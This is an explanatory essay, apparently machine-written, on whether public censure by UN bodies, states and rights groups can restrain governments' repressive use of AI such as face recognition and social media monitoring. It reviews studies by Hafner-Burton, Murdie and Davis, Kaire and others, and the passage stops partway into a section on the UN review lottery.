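# Can international naming and shaming enforce norms on government use of AI?

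## What naming and shaming is, and how governments misuse AI

Naming and shaming, also called public censure, means publicly identifying a government as the violator of a norm, a shared rule about how states ought to behave, and urging it to stop. Other governments, UN bodies, newspapers and campaigning organisations all do it. *Sticks and Stones* (2008), by the political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton, gives October 2007 as a typical month. The UN Human Rights Council deplored the violent repression of peaceful demonstrators in Myanmar, Amnesty International condemned Angolan police for torture and killings, and *The Economist* shamed the rulers of Sudan and Zimbabwe in an article.

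Governments now use AI to watch, sort and intimidate people, and international bodies can rarely do more than criticise them in public. Whether such criticism works has long been disputed. *Naming and shaming*, a US Holocaust Memorial Museum review of 23 reports on how the tactic affects mass atrocities and related abuses, found mixed results. Almost all the statistical research concerns killing, torture, imprisonment and political rights, so applying it to AI means extrapolating from one kind of abuse to another.

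Shaming is public criticism of something specific. In *Can Shaming Promote Human Rights?*, a review paper for European policymakers, Kinzelbach and Lehmann count calling a particular detention arbitrary or condemning a particular law, but not a general statement that human rights matter. Sanctions differ from shaming because they take something away, such as trade or access to banks, and court orders differ because they bind the state in law. Diplomats may make exactly the same complaint in private, and many prefer to. Catherine Ashton, then the EU's foreign policy chief, told the European Parliament at her confirmation hearing in January 2010 that talking without the glare of publicity could achieve more. People in prison do not always agree. The Azerbaijani journalist Khadija Ismayilova, expecting arrest in 2014, left a letter in which she told foreigners who could offer only private diplomacy,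 "Thank you, but no."

### What the UN bodies can and cannot compel

The Human Rights Council replaced the UN's Commission on Human Rights in 2006. Its 47 member states meet in Geneva in March, June and September. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, their resolutions are not legally binding, unlike those of the Security Council, but the language can still be blunt. In March 2026, the Council demanded that Iran "immediately and unconditionally" stop attacking and threatening Bahrain, Kuwait and other states, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Concludes Sixty-First Regular Session after Adopting 38 Resolutions* (2026).

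The Council can also send commissions of inquiry or fact-finding missions. The International Peace Institute (2017) traces this power to the Council's founding resolution, which tasks it with addressing violations and responding promptly to emergencies. A commission gathers evidence, reaches preliminary findings and recommends what should follow. Its findings and recommendations create no legal obligation, as an expert witness told Canadian parliamentarians in testimony on openparliament.ca. The Security Council, by contrast, can refer cases to the International Criminal Court.

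Special procedures are independent experts whom the UN Human Rights Council appoints to follow a theme, such as privacy, or a single country. Most of their work consists of writing letters to governments. The Council's *Activities of special rapporteurs, independent experts and working groups* (2025) counts 665 of these letters in 2024, sent to 124 states and 145 other recipients, with a substantive reply rate of about 47 percent. The letters become public after 60 days, or after 48 hours if they concern a law or policy. The shorter delay matters for AI because an expert can publicly object to a bill legalising face recognition before parliament votes.

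The experts can enter a country only with its consent. *Human Rights Council members among least cooperative with UN experts*, an analysis by ISHR, a Geneva organisation that works with human rights defenders, counted 21 requests to visit China that were still unconfirmed in March 2026. Pakistan, another Council member, had received no visit since 2012. The United States and Israel received more letters than any other states in 2025 and gave no substantive reply to any.

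Treaty bodies are committees of independent experts, each of which monitors one UN human rights treaty. Some also rule on complaints from individuals. Treaty bodies cover only states that have joined the treaty they monitor. A government that loses a case can ignore the ruling because, as UChicago News notes, nobody at the UN has the power to enforce it.

That leaves the Universal Periodic Review (UPR), in which UN members question each other's record and make recommendations, and the government under review announces which ones it accepts. Participation is voluntary. *Strengthening the Universal Periodic Review* (2026), by UPR Info, an organisation that promotes the review, identifies only one provision on states that refuse to take part, which says that the Council "will address, as appropriate, cases of persistent non-cooperation". The United States tested that provision on 10 November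 2026, when it failed to attend its review for the second time. Human Rights Watch's *US Failure to Undergo UN Rights Review Should Not be Tolerated* (2026) calls this unprecedented in the review's nearly twenty years and asks other states to make sure that consequences follow. Xinhua's *U.S. skips UN human rights review for second time* (2026) reports that the Council postponed the review to January 2027. UPR Info would go a little further than postponement and keep an absent state out of other countries' reviews until it has completed its own. It opposes holding the review without the state concerned, arguing that the whole procedure is a dialogue.

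### How words might change conduct

If no one can compel a government, naming and shaming can only influence it indirectly. A UChicago News article on the work of political scientist Rochelle Terman mentions such routes as embarrassing leaders, provoking a public outcry and isolating the government.

Embarrassment works on leaders who care what their peers think of them. Campaigners typically compare what a government has promised with what it does, a tactic that Rousseau (2018) examines in a literature review, *Power, Mechanisms, and Denunciations*. The tactic requires a relevant promise and a leader who cares about having a good name among the critics. A government that has ratified the treaty against torture has made such a promise, but government commitments on cameras and algorithms are much less settled.

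The "spiral model", developed by the political scientists Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink and summarised by Kinzelbach and Lehmann, centres on pressure from a government's own citizens. Activists who cannot get a hearing at home join with organisations abroad, which put the abuse on the international agenda. Other states then press the government from above while the activists, now with money and attention from outside, press from below. At first the government denies everything or represses harder, and then it makes insincere concessions. Once it has conceded in public that the norm applies, it finds the norm harder to argue against, and if the pressure lasts, officials may come to take compliance for granted. Because the process needs activists at home to start it, surveillance that identifies them early threatens the mechanism as well as being an abuse in itself.

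Costs can also come from other states and from firms. A donor might cut aid, a parliament might vote for sanctions, an investor might decide the country is too risky, or a company might stop selling cameras to its police. Criticism works here only by giving people with money or market access a reason to act, and they may have stronger reasons not to.

### The uses of AI at issue

Privacy International, a campaigning organisation in London, published its *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology* on 12 October 2026. The report collects cases from both democracies and authoritarian states, covering face recognition, the extraction of data from mobile phones, spyware, social media monitoring and the mass interception of communications. A campaigning organisation picks cases that illustrate a problem, so the collection is good evidence of the range of abuse but not of how common each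 kind is.

Face recognition software turns an image of a face into a set of measurements and compares them with stored images. Police can use it to identify people at a protest without stopping them. In *New report documents authoritarian use of technology across the globe* (2026), a summary on the site of EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, Privacy International describes police using face recognition at protests both openly and covertly, and governments banning face coverings there to make identification easier. It also examines face recognition projects in countries including Brazil. Privacy International's *Protest surveillance into court* reports that prosecutors in Europe, Asia, Africa and the Americas have used material from protest surveillance as evidence, often without telling defendants how the authorities collected it.

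Privacy International's examples of social media monitoring include the US State Department, which now looks at student visa applicants' accounts, and the tracking of protesters in Colombia and Mexico. Officials have always been able to read what one suspect writes, but software lets them do it for every applicant. Amnesty International (2026) says tools from two American companies, Palantir and Babel Street, threaten pro-Palestinian student protesters and migrants. Phone extraction tools collect more than public posts, copying messages, photographs, call logs and notes in one go from the phone or its owner's cloud services.

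Predictive policing means using past records to score people or places by the risk of future crime or unrest. Privacy International's October report has no chapter on it. The closest current practices are in border control. Privacy International's *An Arsenal of Surveillance* (2026) describes immigration authorities feeding possibly inaccurate data about migrants into systems that can influence life-changing decisions about them.

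AI-assisted harassment is the use of generated text, images or automated accounts to threaten or discredit critics. When it crosses borders, as it often does, it is a form of transnational repression, a state's intimidation or surveillance of critics who live abroad. ECNL (2026), a European organisation that works on civil society law, examines AI's role in such repression. It cites the European Parliament's description, which includes blackmail and threats against the families of human rights defenders as well as digital surveillance. Privacy International's *The 'Authoritarian Use of Technology'* (2026) describes the current use of spyware against people from the Gulf states who live in the United Kingdom. Such spyware does not need AI, but AI makes it easier to sort the data the spyware collects and to produce threats afterwards.

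### What AI changes, and what it does not

Watching a person used to require people to follow them, listen to them and read their file. This protected most citizens, because no police force had enough staff to watch everyone. AI can do much of this work, but it still makes errors. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) examines these errors.

A system that predicts who will cause trouble gives each person a score, and someone has to choose the score at which a person is flagged. Lowering that threshold catches more of the state's real opponents but also flags more innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this tradeoff "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". In their example, a system that is right 99 percent of the time screens a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag 1 percent of the other 999,990,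 or about 10,000 people, so only about one alarm in a thousand is correct. If officials raise the threshold until only one innocent person in a thousand is flagged, and the system then catches seven of the ten, it still raises about 1,000 false alarms and misses three real threats.

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better technology cannot solve this, but they overstate the case when they write that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. A lower error rate would change it. If the system wrongly flagged one innocent person in 100,000, the same scan would produce about ten false alarms, and a police force can check ten people in an afternoon. Their better argument is that error rates in politics may never fall that far. People who know that a system is watching for certain words or routes stop using them, so old patterns go out of date. Local officials, whose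 careers depend on the figures, hide or exaggerate trouble depending on whether the central government wants calm or vigilance.

The dilemma is also much weaker when the state already knows whom it wants. As Anastasopoulos and Lian themselves stress, matching a face in a crowd to a photograph on file is far easier than finding unknown dissidents among millions. Face recognition at protests is mostly this kind of matching.

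Errors don't protect people either. A false match can still lead police to detain someone, and people who believe the cameras see everything will censor themselves whatever the error rate. But errors can make people angry. In 2022, during a banking scandal in the Chinese province of Henan, local officials reportedly turned depositors' pandemic health codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest. Anastasopoulos and Lian count episodes like this among the grievances that contributed to the nationwide protests later that year.

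They therefore want democracies and civil society to publicise such failures and to name and shame governments that use AI for repression, with sanctions where suitable. But they recognise that human rights enforcement usually begins with a visible violation, such as a beating or a mass arrest, and that a government able to identify and deter its opponents early may never need to commit one.

### How researchers score abuse

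The same difficulty affects the statistics. To test whether censure works, researchers need a number for how badly each government behaves each year, and they get it by reading annual reports. Hafner-Burton used scores by two political scientists, David Cingranelli and David Richards, who read the US State Department's yearly country reports and rated killing, torture, political imprisonment and disappearance separately, each from 0 (no violations) to 2 (substantial violations), for a total between 0 and 8. For political rights, such as fair elections, she used Freedom House's ratings, on a scale from 0 to 6. To measure censure, she counted Amnesty's press releases and background reports and articles on human rights in *Newsweek* and *The Economist*, and noted whether the UN Commission had passed a resolution against the country. Iran's Amnesty count for 2000 was 19, from eight press releases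 and eleven reports.

These scores are coarse, and a government that tortures half as many prisoners may still score 2. Neither scale includes surveillance, so a state that stopped imprisoning its critics and began tracking them with cameras would appear to improve.

A second problem is the selection problem. The worst abusers attract the most criticism, so simply comparing criticized countries with the rest cannot show what the criticism caused. Suppose, for example, that 20 of 100 countries are severe abusers with an abuse score of 6, and 80 are mild abusers with a score of 2. Critics target 15 of the severe abusers and 5 of the mild ones, which lowers each target's score by one point, and nothing else changes. The next year, the 20 targets average 4.0 (fifteen at 5 and five at 1), while the other 80 countries average 2.25. The targets still score nearly twice as high as the rest, even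 though criticism improved every one of them.

Comparing each country with its own past does not fully solve this, because critics tend to speak up when things are getting worse. Suppose a country's score, where higher is worse, is on course to rise from 2 to 4 to 6. Critics protest when it reaches 4, and because of them the next score is 5 instead of 6. A before-and-after comparison shows a one-point rise after the criticism, and a careless reader would conclude that the critics did harm.

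The attention a government draws also depends on more than the severity of its abuses. In 2000 eleven countries had the worst possible score for political terror, but only three of them, China, Russia and Sierra Leone, were among the ten that Amnesty criticised most. Those ten also included the United States and the United Kingdom, which had low scores for abuse.

Hafner-Burton tried two remedies. She controlled for each country's earlier scores, and she looked for "instruments", facts that help predict which countries attract criticism but have no other connection with abuse. For political terror, she chose the size of a country's armed forces and the share of UN General Assembly votes it missed. This choice is questionable because a large army may itself affect how a state treats its opponents. The instruments also predicted criticism poorly. They scored 6.78 on the usual test of strength,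 below the 7.25 that even its most lenient version requires, and she advised particular caution with those results. A cleaner remedy is to let chance decide which governments face scrutiny and when. The UPR came close to this by accident, because the UN drew lots for the order of review.

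## The case that public censure changes behaviour under the right conditions

Most defenders of naming and shaming claim only that it works when the government needs something from its critics and other people take up the criticism. If they are right, averaging over countries where those conditions hold and countries where they don't should produce mixed results. The claim therefore depends on knowing which conditions matter, and the US Holocaust Memorial Museum found only limited evidence about that.

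### The boomerang and the spiral

Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink's *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998) gave this view its best-known image, the "boomerang". When a government refuses to listen to its own citizens, they take their demand to foreign allies, who can put more pressure on the government. The local group has names, dates and witnesses, while its allies have access to ministers and journalists and are much harder for the government to arrest.

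Relatives of people who disappeared in Algeria in the 1990s have sought international censure of the government for more than two decades, through the Collectif des Familles de Disparus en Algérie, founded in 1999. According to Schoner (2023), in *Naming and Shaming in UN Treaty Bodies*, the group has filed 15 complaints with the UN Human Rights Committee, the treaty body for civil and political rights, and also lobbies the European Parliament and the European Commission. Its spokesperson, Nassera Dutour, told Schoner that Algerian officials "are very aware of their image" and that the filings make the government angry. Yet Al Jazeera reported in 2021 that the Committee had issued 44 decisions on Algerian cases and that Algeria had implemented none of them.

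The spiral model combines several rounds of the boomerang pattern. In *The Power of Human Rights* (1999), Risse, Ropp and Sikkink divide the process into five phases: repression, denial, tactical concessions, "prescriptive status", in which the government ratifies treaties and changes its laws, and finally habitual compliance. They count even denial as progress, because a government that responds to its critics has entered an argument. In the third phase, the government may only release a few well-known prisoners or invite a delegation, but these concessions give activists at home some room to organise.

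The model is hard to test. It predicts that governments will at first respond to criticism with denial, and sometimes with more repression, so a researcher who compares one year with the next may record a failure in a country that is following the predicted path. Defenders of the model can also explain away any failure by saying the country is still in an early phase. *The Persistent Power of Human Rights*, a 2013 sequel, narrowed the claim by adding conditions, such as whether the government controls the people who commit the abuse and how vulnerable it is to outside pressure. By then, other political scientists had begun to test similar conditions with statistics.

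### Allies at home and abroad

Murdie and Davis ran the most direct test of the boomerang in *Shaming and Blaming* (2012). They counted public criticism of about 130 states by more than 400 international human rights organisations between 1992 and 2004, using a database of Reuters reports in which each entry records who did what to whom. One entry records that Human Rights Watch made a demand of the Macedonian government on 1 November 2001.

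*Is Talk Cheap?*, a literature review from McGill University (Greenberg, 2018), describes the rest of Murdie and Davis's design. They measured pressure from below by counting the human rights organisations present in each country. They measured pressure from above by counting criticism from outsiders other than the organisations themselves, such as the United Kingdom's criticism of Iraq on 2 December 2002, which cited an Amnesty report. They scored each government on two standard scales of physical integrity violations (killing, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment), and adjusted for income, population, armed conflict, type of government and dependence on aid.

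Criticism by rights organisations made no difference by itself. It was associated with better treatment where many rights organisations were present in the country or where other outsiders joined in, and most strongly where both were true. Outside pressure mattered more than local presence. In *Shaming and blaming*, their own account for general readers on OpenGlobalRights, Murdie and Davis write that improvement is quite likely under heavy outside attention even in a country with no domestic organisation. If the same held for AI surveillance, it would be good news, because governments that watch their citizens closely tend to allow few independent groups to survive.

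Murdie and Davis adjusted for aid, but that is not enough to support Greenberg's conclusion that reputation explains the result. A government can also lose trade, loans and weapons, and criticism by rights organisations makes economic sanctions more likely, according to *The impact of human rights INGO activities on economic sanctions*.

Outsiders also choose when to act. Foreign ministers may join a campaign because a government is already weakening, in which case the improvement would have come anyway. Local organisations raise a similar doubt, since a government that lets dozens of them work has probably begun to relax its control. Some of the data are also missing. Thirteen years of data on 130 states would give 1,690 observations, but Murdie and Davis had about 1,300. Greenberg points out that gaps in human rights data are rarely random, because information is scarcest where governments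 have the most to hide.

Other research supports the point about pressure from below. Poliscidata's *Human Rights Protests Reduce Both Repression and Oppression in Latin America* summarises a study of seven countries, in which human rights protests were associated with less abuse of both activists and people with no political role. *Makers and Shapers* (Davis, Murdie and Steinmetz, 2012) suggests one reason foreign reports matter inside a repressive state. Citizens there may not notice that abuse is getting worse, and so keep believing that their government respects their rights until someone tells them otherwise.

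### What the government stands to lose

Franklin (2008), in *Shame on You*, studied individual "challenges" rather than yearly country scores. These were protests and similar confrontations with the authorities, 873 in all, in seven Latin American countries between 1981 and 1995. For each one, Franklin examined how harshly the government responded and whether it had recently been criticised over human rights.

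Governments repressed less after criticism, but only where the country had relatively strong economic ties to others, and the effect faded in less than six months. Criticism from campaigning organisations, religious groups and foreign governments reduced repression more than criticism from intergovernmental bodies such as the UN. An effect this brief can easily go undetected in other studies that use annual scores.

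The fall in repression that Franklin found was probably not just the lull after a crackdown. Critics are loudest when repression peaks, so some fall might follow anyway, but it should then have appeared in poorly connected countries too, and Franklin found none there. The politics of the period are harder to rule out as an explanation. Much of Latin America was moving from military to civilian rule, and governments that faced elections and wanted foreign investment had several reasons to repress protesters less. The study also covered only seven countries in one region, most of them closely tied to the United States, so it is weak evidence of how Russia or China would respond to censure.

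*J'Accuse!* (Krain 2012) examined genocides and politicides (mass killings that target people for their politics) under way between 1976 and 2008. It used ordered logit, a statistical method for ranked outcomes, here levels of killing. Criticism from each of Amnesty, Western news media and the UN Commission on Human Rights was associated with less severe killing, so in this case a UN body did seem to matter.

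However, the effect is small and may be limited to some kinds of killing. A later study, summarised in Peace Science Digest, found that criticism helped in politicides but not in killings based on identity. With a single Amnesty report, the chance that a politicide would become less severe rose from 63 to 66.5 percent. If the report caused the change, it made the difference in about one case in 29. The study could not test why criticism might work. Killing also subsides when the perpetrators have won or run out of victims. By then critics have had time to gather evidence and speak up, so late criticism would look effective even if it had no effect.

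Greenberg also reports a result from the same work by Krain that matters more for AI. Criticism had no detectable effect on the two general scales of killing, torture and imprisonment. Krain explains this by suggesting that public censure may restrain only the most extreme acts. Surveillance is far less extreme than mass killing, so Krain's positive finding gives little reason to expect censure to curb it.

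### Autocracies and democracies

Hendrix and Wong (2012), in *When Is the Pen Truly Mighty?*, found that criticism was associated with better conduct in autocracies. It was associated with no change or worse conduct in democracies and in hybrid regimes, which combine democratic and authoritarian elements.

Their explanation is that the effect of foreign criticism depends on whether people at home already know about the abuse. When an elected government abuses people, its opposition and newspapers have usually said so. The government has already decided that the policy is worth any votes it loses, and voters learn nothing new from a foreign report. An autocrat may have relied on secrecy when deciding that the abuse was worthwhile, and exposure from abroad changes that calculation.

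Hendrix and Wong measured criticism by counting Western press reports and Amnesty publications, including Urgent Actions, which are public appeals for named individuals. Unlike most researchers in this field, they studied civil liberties as well as physical abuse, which makes their work more relevant to surveillance. When they used a second index of civil rights, covering speech, movement, religion and political participation, Urgent Actions were again associated with more freedom in autocracies and less elsewhere.

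If the argument carries over to AI, outsiders should focus on secret systems and expect little from criticising a democracy whose parliament has openly debated face recognition. But some autocracies want people to know about the cameras, because knowing keeps them quiet, so exposure doesn't threaten those governments.

These results fit poorly with others. Murdie and Davis found that domestic organisations help, while Hendrix and Wong found that domestic opposition and a freer press are associated with no effect or a harmful one. Einolf's *After 50 years of global effort to abolish torture, much work remains* lists countries moving from autocracy to democracy among the places where naming and shaming seems to work, but many of those are the hybrid regimes in which Hendrix and Wong saw no benefit. The findings may still be compatible, because a country can have a movement able to use a foreign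 report without having a press that has already printed its contents, or the reverse.

Some of the pattern could also come from how abuse is measured, without any difference in how governments behave. Researchers build the standard abuse scales partly from Amnesty's annual reports, so Amnesty is a source of both the criticism and the data used to judge its effect. When it pays more attention to a country, it may also record more abuse there, which would hide real improvement. This would happen most where its researchers can work freely, as they can in democracies.

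### Rulings by the UN Human Rights Committee

Schoner's study avoids some of these problems because the criticism comes as a ruling whose timing the government cannot predict. The Human Rights Committee takes about four years on average to decide a complaint. Schoner collected 984 complaints against repressive states. The data cover 56 such states, each from the year it began to accept complaints until 2016 or until its record had clearly improved. Human rights monitors have looked harder for abuse and judged it more strictly over time, and the study uses a measure of abuse that corrects for this known flaw in the older scales.

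Governments' respect for physical integrity rights improved slightly in the year the Committee ruled that they had violated those rights. Filing a complaint had no effect, and neither did rulings in the government's favour, as one would expect if the Committee's public verdict is what matters. However, the Committee ruled for the government in only 14 of the 412 physical integrity cases it decided on the merits, so the comparison rests on few cases.

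The improvement is very small. According to the online appendix to *Naming and Shaming in UN Treaty Bodies*, each ruling raises a country's score by about 0.024 on a scale from roughly −2.8 to 2.8, while a war lowers it by about 0.23. It would take nearly ten rulings in a year to offset a war, and no country in the sample received more than eight. Schoner calls the effect short-lived because conduct does not keep improving in later years, although it does not measurably worsen either.

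The gain comes from cases in which a lawyer or an organisation represented the victim, which make up about 62 percent of rulings. Schoner attributes this to the organisations publicising the verdict, taking it to journalists and raising it in Brussels and Geneva. But they may also pick cases in countries where officials are already sensitive, in which case representation would be a sign of a promising case rather than the cause of its success.

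A more serious difficulty is that the result is no longer statistically significant in the appendix, when Schoner accounts for other criticism a country received and compares each country only with its own past. Schoner attributes this to smaller samples, of 500 to 771 observations instead of 994. Smaller samples make estimates less certain but don't usually shrink them, and in three of the four checks the estimate falls to about zero. The smaller samples cover different years, which may explain part of the drop.

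Rulings on physical abuse had no effect on freedom of expression or association. This shows only that the benefit did not spread, since a ruling on torture would not be expected to free the press. Belarus provides stronger evidence that censure can fail to protect these freedoms. The Committee has ruled against it 104 times, and only 17 of those rulings concerned physical abuse. Many of the others concerned the suppression of speech and assembly, the rights that surveillance of protesters threatens most directly, and Belarus has ignored many of them. Schoner suggests that Russian backing may make Belarus less sensitive to its reputation. In an earlier dissertation, *Repressive Regimes and Individual Petitions in the Human Rights Committee* (2022), Schoner argues that economic dependence on the European Union makes an adverse ruling more damaging, which agrees with what Franklin found in Latin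 America.

### Rankings as pressure

A resolution usually names one country, while a ranking names all of them every year. Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons studied this kind of pressure in *Politics by Number* (2015), using the US State Department's annual report on human trafficking, which sorts governments into tiers. Countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime once the report covered them, and also when it criticised them harshly.

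Kelley and Simmons argue that a grade is powerful because it is simple. Ministers can see at once that their country ranks below its neighbours. Opposition politicians and foreign officials deciding whom to deal with can quote the grade without reading the report.

Their evidence has two limits. They measured whether a country passed a law against trafficking, and a government can pass such a law and then prosecute nobody. The United States can also withhold some kinds of aid from countries in the lowest tier, so it is hard to say how much of the response was due to embarrassment and how much to the threat of losing aid. If a campaigning group published a ranking of governments' AI surveillance, it would embarrass governments without threatening their aid.

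### Monitoring as deterrence

Several of these researchers found that criticism alone does little. The political scientist José Kaire accepts that result but argues that it doesn't capture how criticism works. In OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming campaigns as a human rights tool*, Kaire compares criticism to a threat that works best when nobody has to carry it out.

Suppose a hundred governments would all like to beat protesters. Forty hold back because reporters are watching. The other sixty go ahead because they have decided they can live with the criticism, so it doesn't change their behaviour when it comes. A researcher who studies what governments do after being criticised sees only those sixty and concludes that criticism is useless, even though all one hundred would have beaten protesters if no reporters had been watching.

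Kaire's example is Mexico in 1994. The army had surrounded the Zapatistas, a small guerrilla group fighting for the political inclusion of indigenous people, and many observers expected a massacre. Despite its long record of crushing dissent, the government negotiated instead. Kaire thinks it held back because journalists and activists around the world were following events.

Kaire tested this idea by measuring monitoring worldwide from 1976 to 2017. Monitoring here means how much human rights information is available about a country and how strong the network that produces it is. Torture was about 60 percent less common at the 95th percentile of monitoring than at the 5th. Few countries move that far, so the gain from a realistic increase would be smaller. About 85 percent of countries saw statistically significant improvements as monitoring grew, but criticism itself had no effect.

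This result is impressive for two reasons. Closer monitoring normally uncovers more torture, so a fall in recorded torture is hard to explain as an artefact of measurement. "Stealth" torture, which leaves few marks, also fell. This is evidence against the suspicion, encouraged by Hafner-Burton's results, that governments under scrutiny switch to less noticeable abuses.

Weak monitoring may be a result of torture rather than a cause of it, because governments that torture also expel reporters and close rights groups. Kaire's comparison also cannot separate fear of foreign criticism from fear of local courts, because good documentation helps prosecutors as well as campaigners. Einolf offers some separate support, noting that signing the UN convention against torture seems to change little, while countries that also accept UN monitoring visits do seem to torture less. However, those countries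 chose to accept the visits, and a government that plans to torture people has good reason to refuse them.

### What this view asks of censure over AI

None of these researchers studied AI, and surveillance differs from torture in ways that may matter. If their findings carry over, censure works only when the target needs something from the states criticising it. It is more likely to change the behaviour of a government that sells to the European Union or borrows abroad than one with an indifferent patron, as Belarus has. Other governments also have to join the campaign, since criticism by rights organisations alone had no effect in Murdie and Davis's data.

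Someone also has to supply the facts. In torture cases, the source is often a former prisoner or a relative. A protester whom software has identified in a crowd may never find out, so lawyers, engineers and officials who know how the police use a system matter more than they did in the campaigns these studies examined. The facts should also be new to the public, so exposing a secret contract is likely to work better than condemning a policy that ministers have already publicly defended.

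The criticism should also make clear what stopping the practice would involve. Kahn-Nisser (2021), in *For better or worse*, argues that criticism works better when combined with credit for progress, because the two together help officials understand how to meet their obligations. Police can act more easily on a demand to delete a particular database than on a demand to respect privacy.

Timing may be the hardest condition to meet. Franklin's six months might be long enough to delay a vote on a face recognition law, but a camera network lasts for years. If Kaire is right, the people who document abuse need to start work before the government buys the system, because a government that has bought one has already decided it can bear the criticism.

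## The case that censured governments change what shows and hide the rest

A government can respond to criticism without giving up the practice its critics object to. It might hold an election and then beat people who queue to vote, or free a famous prisoner and arrest a dozen unknown ones. Political scientists who suspect this is common have proposed two mechanisms. Substitution means a government reduces the abuse its critics named and increases another. Reactivity means people change their behaviour because someone is watching, often only where observers can see it. If either occurs, campaigners can get the change they asked for without making people safer.

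### Small rises in torture, shaky gains in political rights

Hafner-Burton's study covers 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. She scored each country from 0 to 3 for each year, with one point for each kind of critic that criticized it (Amnesty, the news magazines and the UN Commission). She then compared the score with the country's abuse a year later, adjusting for earlier abuse, wealth, population, war, democracy and the treaties it had ratified.

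Each extra point on the index went with a rise of 0.047 in the torture score and 0.029 in the disappearance score. These rises are small, since both scores run from 0 to 2 in whole steps. If a group of countries each gained one more critic, the rises would amount to one country in 21 moving up a step on torture and one in 34 on disappearances. A country that went from no critics to all three would rise by about 0.14 on torture, or 7 percent of the scale. The two rises are probably not due to chance, since each would turn up less than 2 percent of the time if criticism and abuse were unrelated. Killings and political imprisonment showed no clear rise in the same test.

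The evidence that political rights improve is weaker than she suggests in her summary. A year after criticism, the change per point was 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 6, which she could not distinguish from zero. After three years it was 0.070, which was statistically significant. In 40 countries with complete data, she also found better political rights after criticism in the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania. But when she compared each country only with its own past, the improvement disappeared in all four regions. In the same comparison, the rise in killing, torture and imprisonment was still clear only in the Americas.

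Her attempt to correct for the selection problem doesn't settle the matter either. Using two weak instruments, army size and missed UN votes, she estimated that each additional point on the index was associated with a combined abuse score 0.166 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 8. That is three times the ordinary estimate, but the margin of error is so wide that the true figure could be well below zero.

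She urges caution because the method's results move back towards those of the plain comparison it was meant to replace, with the same bias, when the facts used to predict who gets criticised predict it poorly. The two sets of results broadly agree, but this is weak evidence for either, because they would tend to agree even if both were wrong. For political rights, she added American military assistance and development aid, which made the prediction much better. But donors often ask for elections in return for aid, so aid can change political rights without any public criticism.

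### Leaders who will not stop and leaders who cannot

Hafner-Burton offers two explanations for the mixed pattern. The first is that governments may lack the capacity to stop some abuses. A president can get an election law passed in a few weeks, but torture happens in police stations and prisons, where the central government may not control the officers. The second is that leaders act strategically. A leader holds an election to satisfy critics, who can see it, and then uses violence to keep it from changing anything.

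General Sani Abacha seized power in Nigeria in November 1993 and jailed the winner of that year's presidential election. In 1995 he had the novelist Ken Saro-Wiwa hanged along with eight other campaigners against the oil industry's damage to the Niger Delta. Amnesty, Human Rights Watch, the Western press and the UN all condemned him. Abacha responded with a video and a book called *Not in Our Character*, which blamed foreign propaganda for the country's bad image, and his government staged rallies meant to look spontaneous. He also held local elections while his forces terrorised people to keep them from the polls.

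Olusegun Obasanjo, whom Abacha had imprisoned, became president after Abacha's death. He opened public investigations into past abuses and fired senior officers, and Freedom House recorded dramatic gains in political rights. Yet violence flared, mostly between armed ethnic and local groups, and almost 1,000 people died within a few months. Both periods combined political improvements with bloodshed, but only Abacha was substituting one kind of abuse for another.

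Hafner-Burton admits that she cannot tell the two explanations apart from her statistics. The difference matters to campaigners because a government that has lost control of its police needs help with training and courts, while one that is cheating needs more pressure. She also concedes that governments might have behaved worse without the criticism, and cites the Israeli army's restraint during the Palestinian Intifada as a possible example.

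### Swapping one abuse for another

An index of how many critics spoke doesn't record what they objected to, so it is poorly suited to detecting substitution. In 2019 two American political scientists, Jacqueline DeMeritt and Courtenay Conrad, instead recorded which physical integrity violation the UN's human rights body had condemned in each country, then checked what happened to that violation and to the others.

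Their theory starts from the leader's fear of losing power. When the UN condemns a government, the leader's opponents take it as a sign that the world is on their side, and they gain something to rally around. The leader therefore feels less secure just as one method of repression has become harder to use. Giving up repression altogether looks dangerous, so the leader turns to a method that nobody has condemned. As the theory predicts, condemnation of one abuse was associated with less of that abuse and more of the others.

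DeMeritt and Conrad sensibly used the UN as the critic, which avoids the double counting that arises when Amnesty supplies both the criticism and the abuse scores. But they "hesitate to argue that these results are causal" and offer them as evidence of a correlation. The UN does not pick its targets at random, and it rarely condemns one kind of abuse alone. Only 17 percent of the country-years in which it condemned at least one physical integrity violation involved a single kind, so there are few clear cases of a leader being criticized for one method but not the others.

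The ordinary course of a crackdown could produce the same correlation. Suppose soldiers shoot demonstrators in the spring and the UN condemns the killings that summer. By the following year, killings have fallen because the protests have ended, and more of the government's opponents are in prison. Substitution predicts this pattern, but the government might have done the same without the UN's condemnation.

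Strezhnev, Kelley and Simmons (2020) challenge this line of research in *Testing for Negative Spillovers*. They call strategic substitution "counteraction" and distinguish it from backlash, in which outside pressure itself provokes resistance. They argue that most research on counteraction shows only that both outcomes correlate with outside pressure. This doesn't establish substitution, which is a claim about how the two outcomes are connected. For example, criticism might persuade a president to hold elections and also encourage a guerrilla army, whose captured fighters the police then torture. Criticism would have caused both the improvement in elections and the rise in torture, but the government would not have substituted one for the other.

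To show that governments trade one abuse for another, a researcher has to show that the improvement itself led to the new abuse. Strezhnev and colleagues propose mediation analysis for this, which separates the part of an effect that comes through the reform from the part that does not. They combine it with sensitivity analysis, which measures how large a hidden flaw would have to be to overturn the result. Neither Hafner-Burton nor DeMeritt and Conrad ran this kind of test.

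Kaire's finding that "stealth" torture fell as monitoring grew is also evidence against substitution. So substitution among physical abuses is plausible, and some good individual cases support it, but nobody has established it as a general pattern.

A condemned government may move to abuses that are not physical. This version of the argument matters most for AI, but it has hardly been tested. DeMeritt and Conrad note the possibility but left such abuses out to keep their model manageable.

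### Why a lottery helps

Better evidence on reactivity comes from the UPR, the review that every UN member is supposed to undergo. On 21 September 2007 the Human Rights Council drew lots to decide the order of the first round, and it later kept the same order for the following rounds. *International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability* (Schmidt 2025), a draft dated August 2025, treats the draw as an experiment and follows UN members from 2008 to 2020.

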